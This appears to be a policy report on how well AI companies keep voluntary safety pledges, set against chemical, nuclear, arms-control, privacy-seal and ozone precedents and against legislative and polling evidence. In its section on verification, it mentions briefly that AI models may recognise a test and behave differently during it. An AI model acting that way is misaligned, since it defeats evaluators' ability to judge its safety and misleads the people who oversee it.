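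The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. But Inflection, which signed in July with OpenAI, scored 37 per cent, the same as Palantir, which signed in September.

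Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies are too low to produce that average.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. This commitment is very important in a partial agreement, because anyone who steals a signatory's weights can remove the safeguards and use the model without being bound by the agreement.

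A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well and keep quiet about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Several of the companies also do little model development, so they have less to protect.

Some high scores are misleading too. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even if a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

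Companies did much better on easy promises than on demanding ones. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum where members could share information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The audit measures what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required disclosure. It also can't show whether a company did anything new after signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future agreements publish a report after six months stating what they changed.

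### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four companies later joined the original 16, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

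Sources differ on how many companies failed to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight failures out of twenty. Both counts include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

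Three of the twelve frameworks can't be credited to the Seoul summit, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it began. Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, nine did.

The latest check covers only seven of the twenty Seoul signatories. It is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and grades leading developers twice a year. As of 3 June 2026, five of the seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai) still had not. There appears to be no newer count of all twenty.

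Counts from 2026 are also weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises. Since 1 January, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so an American company that updates its framework may now be doing so to comply with the law rather than to keep its promise.

A company without a published framework may still test its models, as Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.3. DeepSeek, which didn't sign in Seoul, has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication abilities but didn't publish the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

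### What the frameworks are worth

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework is poor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the twelve that existed. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent. The commitments were often so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them.

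For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
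| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | 0.33 |

Even the better frameworks leave a lot to the company's discretion. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. xAI sets danger thresholds but has no procedure that ties crossing one to a decision about release. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after company staff had been using it widely for some time, which is too late to prevent an accident inside the company.

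Incident reporting was also weak. OpenAI said in the questionnaire that no written policy required it to notify any outside body, although it had signed the EU Code, which calls for reports of serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities. It didn't say which companies had shared information or what it was, so outsiders can't tell whether one developer's warning ever helped another.

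The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it for the index and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also scores companies on whether they endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely, which is a political position as much as a safety practice. Mistral, which develops open-weight models, objected that the method doesn't suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

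A company can also stay in compliance by weakening its commitments. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, including the one Anthropic withdrew in February 2026. An audit that compared each company's conduct with its current framework would miss these changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

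### Whether test results changed any decisions

The most demanding promise made in Seoul was to hold back models that are too risky. Test results have affected some releases. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. More recently, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

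OpenAI released an earlier Astra model even though its outside testers had doubts. No developer is publicly known to have permanently abandoned a model because its risks were too high.

These cases are fairly good evidence that a safety framework can influence a company's decisions, but much weaker evidence that signing an agreement can, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks before the Seoul summit.

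### Why comparing signatories with outsiders misleads

The seven companies in the index that signed in Seoul have an average score of 1.45, compared with 0.67 for the two that did not sign. This difference does not by itself show that signing makes a company more careful.

The selection effect is the main reason not to attribute the whole difference in safety between signatories and outsiders to the pledge. Suppose signatories score 70 on some measure of safety and outsiders score 40, but the signatories would have scored 62 if nobody had asked them to sign. The pledge then accounts for only 8 of the 30 points.

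The White House audit suggests how large these prior differences can be. The July signatories scored 24 points higher than the September ones. Both groups had signed and had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so signing can't explain the gap.

The comparison in the index is also partly circular, because signing the Seoul commitments is one of the index's 37 indicators, and reviewers gave companies without a framework some credit for signing relevant commitments.

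Selection can also hide a pledge's benefits. If the companies with the worst records sign to repair their reputations, signatories may look worse than outsiders even though the pledge has improved their conduct.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing how much signatories and non-signatories change after the pledge, rather than how well they perform. But a company may sign just when it was about to improve anyway. Researchers can also predict who will sign from something unrelated to safety, much as the Kyoto study used International Criminal Court membership.

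Neither method is practical for AI yet. There are few frontier developers, even fewer have stayed out of the agreements, and nobody measured how dangerous each company's work was before the first pledges. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had thousands of plants, and from 1987 the law required them to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared tougher regulation, and in the late 1980s their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and relations with the public. Companies had to accept the codes to belong to the association, but they reported on their own progress, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

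Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the plants' reports from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared plants with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

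Members may still have had some other disadvantage that slowed them down. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, addresses this possibility using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. Like the Kyoto study, it predicts membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. Members may have polluted more because belonging to a respected programme relieved them of some pressure from regulators and neighbours, though the estimate doesn't establish the cause.

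The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

The difference makes sense if companies keep the promises that serve their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's plant and may kill its workers, while pollution from the plant mostly harms people living nearby. If AI companies behave similarly, a pledge should do more to prevent theft of a developer's model than criminal misuse of a model it has sold. The poor scores for protecting weights don't fit this prediction well, but companies may have scored poorly only because they keep their security measures secret.

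From 2005, the chemical association tightened the programme by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Martina Vidovic, Magali Delmas and Neha Khanna, 2019) found no clear evidence that the change made members cleaner than comparable non-members.

This is discouraging for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors. But the chemical auditors checked whether a company had procedures for managing pollution, not whether it polluted less. An AI auditor would have a better chance of finding a broken promise by examining test results and the decisions that followed than by only confirming that the company had a testing procedure.

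### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies built a much stronger system of self-regulation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works. Its title refers to the companies' fear that another serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all.

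The institute usually sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. The team members watch people at work and read documents. The institute then grades the plant and discusses the results with the chief executives of all the companies together, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

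The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can shut down a plant. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting the owner to fix it, but this peer pressure had much more force after the government closed the plant. The institute then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and senior executives soon left.

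Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1980, and the country has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. The institute's contribution is uncertain because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders to compare with members, and because the government tightened its own rules during the same years.

Like nuclear companies in the 1980s, AI companies have reason to fear that one company's disaster would bring strict regulation on all of them. But most of those nuclear companies sold electricity in regions where they had no competitors, so they could show one another their methods and admit mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, which helps explain why they haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

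The institute also keeps its inspection reports confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to be candid, but the public has to trust that somebody is acting on the results. The White House audit gave points only for published evidence, so much of the institute's work would have scored zero under it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. Unlike the AI pledges, it is binding. The Soviet Union was a founding member, but around the time the treaty took effect in 1975, it was greatly expanding its secret germ weapons programme, which became the largest in history, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work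 took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right under the treaty to inspect the site.

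Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union, a signatory, had broken the treaty on a very large scale for more than 15 years.

American compliance isn't good evidence that the treaty worked either. It is also a selection effect, since President Nixon had ended the country's offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign.

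Insiders exposed the Soviet programme when no inspector could, so protecting people who report wrongdoing may be especially valuable for AI agreements that lack inspections. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

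### What verification and penalties change

Verification and penalties depend on each other. Suppose a company cares only about money and could save an amount C by breaking a promise. If the chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is F, it keeps the promise only when C is less than p × F. If either p or F is zero, the company breaks the promise, however high the other is.

The Soviet Union faced almost no chance that a breach would be confirmed, and it could veto action against it. Responsible Care certification brought in outside auditors, but they didn't check emissions, and members still faced little punishment for polluting. Nuclear operators faced frequent inspections by people who knew what to look for, and their regulator could close their plants.

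Some AI penalties are also weak deterrents. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, California's maximum penalty of $1 million deters it only from breaches that would save it less than $100,000. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, which at the same odds would deter breaches that would save it up to $60 million. A scandal may hurt a company more than the fine does.

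Some promises are also much harder to verify than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI companies' voluntary commitments with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material. A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. It is therefore easier to check whether a developer waited 14 days before using a new model than whether the model is safe.

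Even with good verification, a violation may go unpunished for a long time. Rost points out that the nuclear agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations.

Rost rated the AI commitments as failing on accountability because companies' own reports were the only check on them. The ratings are one person's judgement from April 2026, and that criticism is now partly out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outside evaluators in. This should raise the chance that somebody notices a broken promise, but the evaluators can't fine a company or stop a release. California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but only if the evidence reaches the state.

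## Whether pledges make the public and legislators relax

California can penalise a developer that ignores its own safety framework because legislators turned a voluntary promise into law. Critics of pledges instead expect a promise to calm voters and legislators, so that legislators never pass a law. Their argument holds only if people give a weak pledge more credit than it deserves. The most direct tests of whether people do this come from environmental policy.

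### Experiments on environmental pledges

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped them study the activists. The experiments covered support for regulation on six environmental issues, according to Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*.

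Participants learned about voluntary programmes in which companies limited the environmental damage they did. Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is perhaps unsurprising for voters, since most people know little about any one environmental rule, but activists and officials should be harder to reassure.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This suggests that AI agreements, none of which includes everyone, discourage legislation less than a complete agreement would, as long as people know that somebody is missing. They would not have learned that from Macron's post about the Paris Call.

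In an article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) explains why a company might want the public and legislators to relax. By doing more than the law requires, it can signal to citizens, activists and politicians that it is dealing with the problem and that burdensome rules are unnecessary. In one of his examples, stock exchanges may head off a tax by using circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

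An example with invented numbers shows why a modest promise can be enough. Suppose an industry does 100 units of harm a year, and a law would prevent 60 of them but cost the equivalent of 40 to pass and enforce. The law is worth having because it yields a net gain of 20 units.

Now suppose the companies promise to prevent 25 units of harm. The law would prevent only 35 more, which is less than its cost of 40, so legislators drop it. If companies responsible for only half the harm sign, the promise prevents 12.5 units. The law would then prevent another 47.5, which is more than its cost, so legislators should still pass it.

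Dropping the law is reasonable in the first case, because a kept promise that imposes little burden gives a gain of 25 instead of 20. But if legislators believe the promise prevents 25 units and it really prevents 5, they have given up a gain of 20 for a gain of 5. The public can also lose if the 40 units are mostly the legislators' own political trouble, which doesn't burden anyone else.

Dana and Nadler argue similarly, though informally, that crowding out laws might benefit society because companies can sometimes regulate themselves more cheaply. But the benefit may be smaller than a law's, and it depends on the companies making a genuine effort. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the contest between activists, companies and regulators over time and found that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

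Delay is probably worse in AI than in most environmental policy. If the AI Security Institute's trend continues, a legislature that waits a year to see how a pledge works will be regulating models that can handle cyber tasks about six times as long as current models can.

No similar experiment on AI safety pledges is known, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could show some voters a neutral description of the White House Accord, tell others which developers had not signed, and tell a third group nothing, then ask all of them whether the government should have to review new models. They could also show some people the critics' reaction to test whether it cancels the reassurance.

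Until somebody does this, the environmental results are the best guide to AI, though they may overstate or understate the effect of pledges. The effect may be smaller outside experiments, which make sure that participants hear about a pledge, whereas many voters may never have heard of the Accord. Experiments also measure what people say they want, and a small fall in support need not lose a bill any votes. But the effect may be larger for AI, because AI is harder to understand than most pollution and people may rely more on what companies tell them.

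### Trust seals that attracted the wrong websites

A promise can also mislead people because of who chooses to make it. Around 2000, many websites paid to display a seal showing that a certifying organisation had approved how they handled users' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with these seals to sites without them.

Edelman took an independent measure of the sites' behavior from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems signed up to each site with a separate email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed any programs the site offered on isolated virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman applied the results to about half a million of the most popular sites.

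| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The TRUSTe result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. BBBOnLine did better, but only three of its sites failed, so its result could be luck.

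Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people who most want something are the ones whose hidden qualities make them the worst candidates, as when bad drivers want the most car insurance. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and the issuer does no real checking. The seal brings an honest site $6,000 in extra business and a dishonest site $20,000, because visitors had more reason to avoid the dishonest site and it makes more money from each one it wins over. Both sites buy the seal, but the dishonest one is far more eager. If the issuer checked properly, rejecting the dishonest site four times out of five and keeping its fee, applying would bring that site only $4,000 on average, less than the fee, so it would not apply.

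TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It earned its money from the sites it certified, so each refusal cost it a fee. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years.

BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. Its slow evaluations caused a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped taking new applicants. The stricter scheme was better but stayed small. AI agreements face the same conflict between demanding terms and wide membership.

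TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be accurate, because TRUSTe's rules were about privacy policies, and a site could follow them while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice. A company that keeps a narrow promise can still give people a false sense of security if they read the promise broadly.

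Edelman suggests that a certifier with a worthless seal can stay in business for years on the reputation of its first members, because some people are slow to learn to ignore the seal. TRUSTe had 28 members in January 1998, and none of them later failed SiteAdvisor's tests. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4 per cent failed. Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them, so the trend is less certain than the figures for a single date.

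Regulators gave the seals credit too. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was threatening. In 1999 the FTC endorsed the seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Officials thus relied on a weak voluntary scheme, and this did not require most voters to be fooled. The seals clearly crowded out regulation only if the FTC would otherwise have adopted the rules, which is hard to know.

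AI developers that sign pledges don't yet show the adverse selection seen among TRUSTe's members, since the Seoul signatories have better safety grades on average than the two companies that stayed out. The White House commitments of 2023 show a faint sign of it, as the later signatories scored lower than the first seven. The danger would grow if signing started to win customers or government contracts while nobody checked the signatories, because reckless developers would then have the most to gain from signing.

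### What the polls can show

Americans distrusted AI companies' promises before the Accord, and there is little sign that earlier pledges had reassured them. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a survey, published less than three weeks after the first White House commitments, in which 82 per cent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. In the same survey, 56 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate it and 14 per cent opposed the idea.

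Voters still wanted binding rules three years later. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), they preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. The institute, which also commissioned the 2023 poll, favours regulation, so its choice of questions calls for some caution.

In June, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules that the industry itself proposes (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). About 43 per cent thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 per cent that they were mainly meant to protect the public, and a third were unsure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the Accord, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough.

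These figures count against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people stop worrying once they hear a promise, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. If 80 per cent of people would have been dissatisfied without the pledges and 75 per cent were dissatisfied after them, the pledges would have calmed one person in twenty, even though polls still showed most people dissatisfied.

To detect such a change, pollsters would have to ask many people the same question before and after a pledge. Verasight's margin of error was 2.8 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two surveys of that size is about 4 points, so a shift of 5 points would be barely detectable. An event between the two surveys, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could also move opinion by more than that.

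After the Accord, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the November midterms said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This is useful because it measures how much people cared. People can keep telling pollsters they favour a law after they have stopped voting on it, and most of the other polls would not detect that kind of relaxing.

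But the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, and many people object to a data centre near their home for reasons unrelated to losing control of a model. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent supported a ban on local data centres. The exit poll is therefore consistent with the public still being worried five weeks after the Accord, but it doesn't show what people were worried about or how the Accord affected their worry.

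American opinion may not match opinion in other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people chose between sets of AI rules that differed in several features at once. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, safety to innovation, and international rules to national ones. But Brazilians slightly preferred company self-regulation to government authority, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference between the two. A pledge might satisfy more people in those three countries than in the United States.

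In the same experiment, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology companies made no significant difference. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses survey data from 2023, found that people with more trust in AI itself may be less supportive of government intervention. If these patterns are causal, a pledge that makes a company look responsible should barely reduce demand for a law, but one that persuades people the technology is safe could reduce it more.

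### The Senate bills that failed around the Accord

A handful of senators can stop a bill that most voters want, so polls matter less if a pledge gives a few legislators an excuse to block it. At first sight, this is what happened on 29 September 2026, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord. One Republican senator's objection stopped Virginia Democrat Mark Warner's bill on mandatory review of AI models. Warner vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

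The Senate can pass a bill quickly if all its members agree, but a single senator can block that procedure, so an objection is little evidence of what the rest of the Senate would do. It would be evidence of crowding out if the objector had cited the Accord as a reason not to pass the law, or if other senators had withdrawn their support because of the Accord, but the date alone doesn't establish either.

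Other bills failed in the same way at about the same time. On 16 September, nearly two weeks before the Accord, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to win quick approval for a bill that would require a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first and that such a broad rule might cover search engines and software that doctors use to check prescriptions.

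Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. The reasons Anews reports for Paul's objection don't include a company's promise, which suggests that legislators who want to wait can find other reasons to do so.

The day after the Accord, Senator Ted Cruz blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) attributes this to a long-running dispute between them over how to regulate AI. The Accord does not cover deepfakes, so it could hardly have replaced the bill.

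The Senate's more serious effort was also in trouble before anyone signed the Accord. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had come to a standstill. Cruz said the parties had not agreed on the text and the committee could not take it up before the election. He said this frustrated him. The disagreement he described was between the two parties, although senators may have known the Accord was coming.

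The voluntary scheme that Trump created by executive order on 2 June is better evidence for the critics. It lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, if companies take part. Semafor's reporters, who were covering attempts to reach a deal on AI legislation, called the unexpected order "another wrench in the works". When asked about the way forward, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he wanted a few days "to put everything together again".

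Here a voluntary arrangement did disrupt work on a law, at least briefly, but it probably didn't stop Congress from passing one. The same reporters could not imagine a deal that year anyway, because Congress struggles to pass even uncontroversial bills and had a long list of other business.

The order also failed to satisfy some of the senators it might have reassured. In August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not publish it. According to Fortune (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand, Warner and three other Democratic senators wrote to demand details. Within two months Warner was asking the Senate for mandatory review. The voluntary version may even have helped him, because he could point to what it left out.

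### Laws passed while pledges were in force

Pledges do not always satisfy legislators enough to prevent laws. California, New York and Illinois, which are among the most important American states, all passed laws on frontier AI while the White House and Seoul pledges were in force.

California's SB 53 made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework compulsory for large developers. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. They treated the voluntary practice as proof that the rule was workable and passed the law to close the gaps in reporting.

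The pledge may have done harm even though a law later passed, because the law might have been stricter without it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on company promises. But the bill that passed a year later required less, and leading companies already did much of what it required.

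Counting laws is also a poor test because pledges and laws often have the same cause. A frightening incident makes companies more willing to make promises and legislators more willing to act. Suppose a legislature has a 20 per cent chance of passing a law in a quiet year and a 60 per cent chance in an alarming one, and that a pledge lowers that chance by 10 points. If companies make pledges in every alarming year and no quiet ones, a law will pass in 50 per cent of the years with a pledge and 20 per cent of the years without one. Pledges would appear to encourage legislation even though each one made a law less likely.

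The November midterms make such comparisons even harder. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. If a federal AI law passes in 2027, the change of majority will probably have influenced its passage more than any pledge helped or hindered it.

Some signs after the election suggest that legislators were not becoming complacent. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Democrats signalled that they would examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues describe ordinary obstacles, such as some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take business from their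 own committees.

The House's FRONTIER Act has become stricter since the Accord. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only where they are weaker than the federal law, so tougher rules in California or New York would stand.

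The Accord did not persuade Trahan that companies were handling the problem, but she was already writing a bill, and the crowding-out claim is about people who were undecided. Obernolte's position is more informative. If he rejects the new audit rules because the companies promised outside audits in the Accord, that would be direct evidence for the critics. It would not be if he rejects them because he wants one national standard, since that kind of disagreement existed before any pledge.

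### When a pledge delays a law and when it drafts one

A pledge is more likely to end up in a law if it contains wording a legislator can copy. "Publish a framework and follow it" can go into a statute almost unchanged, and an official can check whether a company has done it. The Accord's phrase, "robust internal controls", would leave the legislator to work out nearly all of the requirements. A vague promise can still delay a law, because it lets a company say that it has acted.

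How a company responds to a bill is better evidence of its intentions than its promise is. A developer that wants to compete on equal terms should support a law that holds its rivals to its own promise, since it already bears that burden and they do not. Dario Amodei's call for a law that makes every developer wait before using a new model for research is consistent with this. A signatory that opposes a bill requiring only what it has already promised may want the freedom to abandon the promise, may doubt that it can keep it, or may have a narrower objection, such as the size of the fines. The details of its lobbying can help show which reason applies.

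Time limits also help. If legislators announce that they will pass a rule unless companies meet a stated test by a certain date, the companies have a reason to keep their pledge, and legislators don't have to guess how much it prevents. The Accord has no such deadline. Without one, legislators can always decide to wait a little longer, and the evidence that would persuade them to act may be known only to the companies.

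A pledge can also become the basis for a law that holds back regulation. Suppose Congress enacted the Accord's four layers of oversight, let the companies choose the standards, and barred states from requiring more. The pledge would become binding, but California might have to give up stricter rules. Whether the federal law sets a minimum or a maximum for state rules therefore matters as much as whether it passes. The reworked FRONTIER Act would set a minimum. This is also closer to voters' views, since only 16 per cent told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI.

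## Whether partial agreements grow, stall or fall apart

A federal law could bind every American developer but could not make China join. Supporters of partial agreements hope that the missing countries and companies will join later. Four older treaties, on ozone, nuclear weapons, landmines and battleships, also began without some important countries or lost them later.

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. The signatories included the United States and much of Western Europe, but not China or India. China and India used few CFCs at the time, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators, and the CFCs in those refrigerators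 could have cancelled much of the treaty's benefit.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from outsiders a year after it took effect. Later they also had to stop selling CFCs to outsiders and buying products containing CFCs from them. A country that followed the rules without joining could get an exemption, whereas Nordhaus's proposed climate tariff would apply even to goods that outsiders made cleanly.

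In 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund to help poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also got ten extra years to comply.

Good substitutes made all this much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It was already developing replacements, and a worldwide ban would create a market for them. The trade limits, payments and substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

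By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Members had first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then to end it, with rich members required to do so by 1996. A two-thirds majority can speed up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. This avoids the veto that makes most agreements hard to tighten. Members have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-damaging chemicals on the treaty's list.

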